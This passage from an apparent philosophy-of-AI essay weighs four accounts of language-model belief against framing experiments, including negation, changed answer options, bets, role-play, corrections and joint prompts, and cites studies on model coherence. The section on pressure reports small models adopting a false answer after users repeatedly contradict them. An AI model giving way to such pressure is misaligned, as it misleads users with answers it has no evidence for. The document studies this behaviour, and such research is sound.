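| Plain question | Was Ilse Brandt born in Graz? | 30 |
| Paraphrase | Is Graz the city where Ilse Brandt was born? | 33 |
| Negated question | Is it true that Ilse Brandt was not born in Graz? | 64 |
| Changed options | Was she born in Graz, Linz, Salzburg, Vienna or Innsbruck? | 85 |
| Bet | Will you take a bet that wins 1 point if it was Graz and loses 1 if not? | 28 |
| Hostile user | The five-city question, after a user has insisted three times on Linz | 22 |
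| Assigned role | The five-city question, while playing a Linz tour guide who claims her as a local | 4 |

The next table gives each account's reading of the six framings.

| Framing | Fragments | Question-sensitive belief | In-between believing* | One credence, noisy route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same fragment | Same question | Stable so far | Chance |
| Negated question | No shift expected, unless negation marks a boundary | Same two cells, so no shift expected | It denies both the claim and its negation | A leaning towards "no" |
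| Changed options | No shift expected, unless lists mark a boundary | Five cells replace two, and Graz beats each rival | It picks Graz only from a list | 45% is below half but the highest of five |
| Bet | Same fragment as the plain question | Same two cells, so same answer | Fits its answer to the plain question | Declining is right at 45% |
| Hostile user | Pressure activates another fragment | Same five cells, so no shift expected | It fails the stability condition | Pressure biases the answer, or counts as weak evidence |
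| Assigned role | The role has its own fragment | No shift expected, unless the question is now what the guide would say | Pretence excuses the answer | The answer says little about the credence |

The three-answer gap between the plain question and its paraphrase is not evidence of a real difference, because the standard error of the difference is between six and seven answers. The negated question is harder for Yalcin's account to explain. The model answered "no" 70 times to the plain question and 64 times to its negation, even though both questions divide the possible worlds into the same two cells.

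The five-city result fits both question-sensitivity and the view that the model has one steady set of credences. It repeats the pattern of the crowded lottery, but a model with steady credences would produce the same result by simply naming the likeliest city. Holguín also holds the credences fixed, so the two accounts differ here only over whether to call the model's guess a belief.

The one-credence account can fit all six framings, but it has a free bias for each framing and only one fact to explain. Testing it requires using the same biases to predict the model's answers about other painters.

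### Five tests

The tests below separate the accounts better than one fact can.

| Test | Fragments | Question-sensitive belief | In-between believing* | One credence, noisy route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the alternatives and change the words | A shift only at a boundary fixed beforehand | No shift | No definite prediction | A similar shift for every fact |
| Change the alternatives and keep the evidence | No shift | The favourite may change. For Holguín the odds between two answers stay the same, but for Yalcin they need not | No definite prediction | The favourite may change, but the odds stay the same |
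| Correct the model under one question | The correction stops at the boundary | It may stop at that question (Yalcin) or must reach the questions that are parts of it (Hoek) | It fades, and some dispositions lag behind | It reaches every answer that depends on the fact |
| Ask a joint question that spans two contexts | Two bodies of belief meet, and the model revises one or contradicts itself | The finer question gets a single answer | A mixed or hedged answer | The answer that the one credence supports |
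| Fit one hidden number per fact, then several | One number per fragment predicts better | One number per question predicts better | No short list of numbers predicts well | One number predicts as well as several |

Researchers have run versions of most of these on language models, though rarely with these accounts in mind.

### New words for the same alternatives

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, came closest to running the first test. They used 160 items, such as a pair of sentences that a model had to label "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Every question defined the labels and stated that exactly one applied. For each label X, they asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. They also asked once per item which label applied.

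The tests covered Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with its reasoning switched off. Qwen's probabilities were measured in two ways, from its next-word probabilities for "yes" and "no" and from a figure it wrote out. The probabilities of "yes" to "Is it X?" and "Is it not X?" should add up to 1. The table shows how far the sums were from 1 on average, and how often a system leaned toward the same answer to both questions, out of 480 pairs.

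| System | Average miss | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, next-word probabilities | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

Qwen leaned towards "no" by one measure and towards "yes" by the other, so much of the inconsistency seems to arise between the model's state and its answer, which fits the fourth account. But a single bias for negated questions wouldn't reproduce the pattern, because the average miss by the next-word measure was 0.477 for "entailment" and about 0.11 for labels that themselves mean "false", such as "contradiction".

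Yalcin's account allows a probability to change when the question changes from "Is it X?" to "Which label applies?", because the partition goes from two cells to three, but not when it changes from "Is it X?" to "Is it not X?". Qwen's next-word probabilities showed the opposite pattern, with an average gap of 0.131 where the partition changed and 0.293 where it stayed the same. For Jev, the gaps were 0.091 and 0.064, which is closer to the pattern Yalcin's account requires. Li and colleagues didn't include ordinary paraphrases, so their results don't separate the effect of negation from that of rewording in general. Either effect would count against a partition-based account, since neither negation nor paraphrase changes the partition.

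GPT-5 did much better in an experiment reported in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), where it stood in for 553 people who had judged the chances of Trump and Biden winning various states in 2020. Its probabilities for the two candidates in a state added up to 1 with an average error of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for the people's. Yet it rated the combination as likelier than one of its parts in 18.8% of its judgements about two results together, compared with 58.5% for the people. "Trump wins Ohio" and "Trump wins Ohio and Missouri" answer different yes-or-no questions, so GPT-5 was consistent where the partition stayed the same and sometimes inconsistent where it changed. This is the result most favourable to Yalcin. It is less favourable to Hoek, because both propositions answer parts of the larger question of who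 wins each state, and a rational person's views on those parts would have to fit together.

The design weakens this evidence because GPT-5 could see its last seven answers. The six questions about single states came first, so it could match each probability to the one for the other candidate. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out more generally that separate calls to a model create separate contexts, so the laws of probability alone don't require the answers to agree.

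Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did use separate contexts when they asked 15 models for the probability that a share's next daily return would fall in each of four ranges, or in some combination of them. They measured incoherence by the guaranteed profit that someone could make by betting against the answers. This profit equals the smallest amount by which each answer must be allowed to move for them all to fit a single set of credences. For instance, one set of answers included 0.4000 for one range, 0.3833 for the next and 0.8167 for the two together. The last figure exceeds the sum of the first two by 0.0334, and raising the first two and lowering the last by about 0.0111 each removes the conflict.

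Average incoherence was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The researchers then added irrelevant notes to GPT-OSS-120B's prompts, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and some of these raised its incoherence about tenfold, though only to around two percentage points. Such notes change neither the alternatives nor the evidence. Random noise is not the cause, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. The fourth account therefore needs a route that is biased by irrelevant text rather than merely noisy.

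Other items in the same prompt can matter more than wording. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested models that judged items in batches. Regrouping the batches changed between 11% and 22% of the five main models' decisions about harmfulness and grading, while renaming labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. Regrouping changed under 4% of star ratings, which leave less room for doubt. None of the philosophical accounts predicts this unless a theorist treats every batch as a new fragment.

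### New alternatives for the same evidence

If a model has fixed credences, offering it an extra wrong answer may take some probability from the answers already listed, but should not change the odds between them. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this with almost 300,000 calls to Jev, asking it to sort customers' messages and news stories by topic. For each text, they compared the odds between the right label and its strongest rival before and after adding a third label.

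Every kind of added label shifted the odds, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, compared with about 1.2 between identical repetitions. Even an absurd label, such as a news topic for a message to a bank, shifted the odds, although it received at most 0.1% of the probability. The shift grew with the length of the list, reaching a factor of about 2.8 with 255 labels. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, a single extra label shifted the odds by a factor of two to three.

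These results count against a single steady credence with an unbiased route to the answer, and against Holguín's version of question-sensitivity, on which new alternatives change the guess but not the credences behind it. Yalcin's version fits them, because it lets credences differ from question to question. The effect also disappeared when Rajput and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label, and unrelated questions in the same call had no influence. But the separate questions led to the right label 8.7 percentage points less often than the list did.

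Listing the same answer twice in different words gives a cleaner test, because a paraphrase adds a name for an answer without adding a cell to the partition. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered Jev's average probability for the right label only from 0.656 to 0.640. The two names for the wrong answer mostly shared the probability that one name had received. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, the odds of the right label against the two names combined fell by about a third. Qwen3.5-4B therefore treated an answer as likelier because it appeared twice, and a partition of possible worlds can't represent the difference between listing an answer once and listing it twice.

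In a related effect called unpacking, people judge an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen. Li and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing "neutral or contradiction" with "not entailment" and found the reverse. The explicit list received a lower probability, by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen.

Removing an answer option can matter as much as adding one. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which asks models questions from an international survey of values, illustrates this with a question about the importance of family. Removing "not at all important", which had little probability, might lower "very important" from 84% to 75% and raise "not very important" from 7% to 15%. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" would fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

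None of these experiments reproduces the pattern in the Brandt example, where the favourite changes while the stated probabilities stay the same. To look for it, a researcher would have to collect a model's probabilities for all the alternatives, merge or split the ones it rejects, and then check both the new favourite and the new probabilities.

### Pressure and a clean start

A hostile user who insists on Linz doesn't change the alternatives, so Yalcin's account doesn't explain why the user succeeds. The other accounts give different explanations, and what happens afterwards could distinguish them.

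In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) put factual questions to eight small models and kept those that a model answered correctly in two wordings. They then contradicted the model up to four times, ending with an appeal to authority, and stopped when it adopted a particular wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer in 52% to 96% of cases. They saved each conversation at that point and continued it in several ways. In 46 such conversations with Llama 3.2 3B, the model answered correctly 16 times when it could see the whole history, and 42 times when the history was replaced with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested, the differences were too small to rule out chance.

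We learn little from a model's return to the right answer in a fresh context alone, since its weights haven't changed and the text that swayed it is gone. Its behavior while that text is still in context is more informative. Five models that had just given way produced 126 continuations under this condition, with 68 right answers, 20 endorsements of the false one, 36 refusals or hedges and 2 other errors. In most cases, then, the model did not go on to behave as if it believed the false claim.

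To decide between the accounts, a researcher could also ask for bets and inferences at this point. If the stated probability, bets and inferences all shift together, the model's credence has changed. If only the direct answer shifts, pressure has biased how the model produces that answer. If some inferences follow the new answer and others the old one, with no pattern, the model fits the description of in-between believing. *BeliefScope* (2026), which tests whether changes are due to evidence or pressure, usefully asks about each claim and its negation, and specifies that the reported number must refer to the exact proposition stated.

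### Following a correction

Suppose the researcher trains the model to answer "Linz" when someone asks where Brandt was born. Linz is in Upper Austria and Graz is in Styria. On Hoek's account, "In which state was she born?" is part of "In which city was she born?", so a rational believer's answer to the state question must change from Styria to Upper Austria. Yalcin's account allows that answer to stay the same. A fragmentation theorist who puts the boundary between chatting and planning expects the new answer in every chat and the old one in travel plans. If the model has one credence, the answer changes in both chats and travel plans.

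The method used to correct a model can itself limit where the correction applies. The implanted facts in Slocum and colleagues' study spread further when the training documents were more varied. *User as Engram* (2026) tests a method that writes a fact into a small part of a model's weights. The researchers wrote in each of four facts using a single phrasing, then tested it with five other phrasings. The model answered 10 of the 20 correctly, mostly those that ended in the same words as the original. None of the philosophical accounts would have predicted a limit that depends on wording. It disappeared when the researchers wrote in each fact using all five phrasings.

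Ordinary training can have the opposite problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, trained four open models on false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They tested facts up to five links away in a network of 432,562 facts, where two facts are linked if they mention the same person, place or thing. At every distance, the models gave wrong answers on about 36% of the facts they had previously got right. Facts whose answers appear in many other facts were the most vulnerable, and similar names explained little of this.

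This spread doesn't support Hoek's web of questions. The links join facts that share a subject, whether or not one follows from another, so most of the changes look like damage rather than inference. A tracing experiment on Brandt should therefore count only answers that the correction implies, such as Upper Austria. It also needs unrelated facts for comparison, to check whether gradual fading is the same kind of damage.

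### One question across two contexts

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 combinations of the four ranges in one prompt, and its incoherence fell almost to zero. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced incoherence, but pairing loosely related events increased it. Yalcin and Hoek would expect a believer to become more coherent when it takes up a finer question that includes the smaller ones. A fragmentation theorist would expect the same if the prompt brings the fragments together.

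Questions about two shares at once had the opposite effect, raising incoherence by 0.0024. More questions give more chances for a conflict, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Sets whose events were more closely linked by logic were still less coherent, by 0.0010 for two shares and 0.0021 for two days. The researchers asked each question in a separate session, and the model's answers about the parts and the wholes did not quite fit one set of credences.

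These forecasts differ only slightly, so they can't show what happens when two firm answers come into conflict. Testing that requires two settings in which a model consistently gives different answers. Suppose it plans a trip to Brandt's birthplace and sends the traveller to Graz, but writes a museum label that names Linz. The joint prompt would ask for the trip and the label together. If the model has two fragments, it should either change one answer to match the other, as Lewis did, or openly contradict itself. If labels merely bias the model towards Linz, the two answers should conflict about as often as they did in separate prompts.

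Agreement between the two answers could also come from copying, because the model reads its first answer while it writes the second. The researcher should therefore ask for the answers in both orders. If the answer given first always determines the other, the model is copying.

### What could count against in-between believing?

Evidence about a model's internals can't easily refute the claim that the model is in between believing* something. As with the biased professor, the claim is only about the pattern of dispositions, so it would hold whether researchers found one store of information about Brandt's birthplace or two.

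A simpler description that predicts the answers equally well could count against the dispositional account. Suppose a researcher records how often the model favours the usual answer for 100 painters under seven framings. A full list of the model's dispositions contains 700 numbers. The one-credence account needs 114: a credence for each painter, plus a tipping point and a slope for each framing, as in Smolin and Wilder's formula. An account with two fragments, each with its own credence for every painter, needs 214.

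The comparison has to use answers that were not used in the fitting, because 700 free numbers will always reproduce the 700 rates they came from. If the 114 numbers predict new answers as accurately as all 700 do, it would be better to say that the model is 45% confident in Graz and leans towards "no" whatever the subject. Calling it in between on Brandt would be misleading. The strongest models came close to this in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, where a second hidden number also added almost nothing. Schwitzgebel could reply that uncertainty is one way to fall short of a stereotype, so the model is still in between. That is consistent with his account, but "in between" then adds no information beyond the credence.

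A single credence for each painter would not be enough if changing the question often changed the painters' order by a large margin. Suppose the model favours the usual answer for Brandt 30 times on the plain question and 64 times on the negated one, while for another painter the counts are 50 and 40. A shared bias can raise or lower the counts for all the painters, but it can't reverse their order. Some reversals will occur by chance, but many large ones would call for at least one more number per painter. If those numbers correspond to settings that the researcher named beforehand, they support fragments, and if they correspond to partitions, they support question-sensitivity. If each new framing needs its own number for every painter, there is no short description, and the full list that Schwitzgebel recommends is best.

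### Which shift suits which account?

Each kind of shift favours one description only after the researcher has ruled out a rival explanation.

| What shifts | Account it suits | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to one prompt vary when someone repeats it | One credence, noisy route | Different reasoning each time, which may change the credence itself |
| A change of format moves all facts in the same direction | One credence, biased route | A bias that depends on the subject |
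| The favourite changes when rivals merge or split, and stated probabilities don't | Question-sensitive belief, in Holguín's version | Effects of the order or number of options |
| The model can use a fact to answer one question but not its reverse | Question-sensitive belief, in Yalcin's version | Cues in the wording that help in one direction |
| Two settings get steady, opposite answers, each with its own consequences | Fragments | Role-play, or a bias in one format |
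| Statements, bets and inferences come apart without a simple pattern | In-between believing* | A difference in what the model is trying to achieve |
| The answer changes with a role and changes back afterwards | None of them | Effects of the role on what the model does outside it |

An observation can move from one row to another as evidence accumulates. The model that answered "Yes" both to "Is this a courts question?" and to its negation belongs with the biased routes if it also says "Yes" to both questions in most other pairs of this kind. If it does so only for stories about small claims, a general leaning towards "Yes" can't explain its answers. A difference in partition can't explain them either, because the two questions have the same cells. The researcher would then have to find out whether the model's other answers about the story divide cleanly between two settings, as they would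 if its beliefs were fragmented, or follow no simple pattern.
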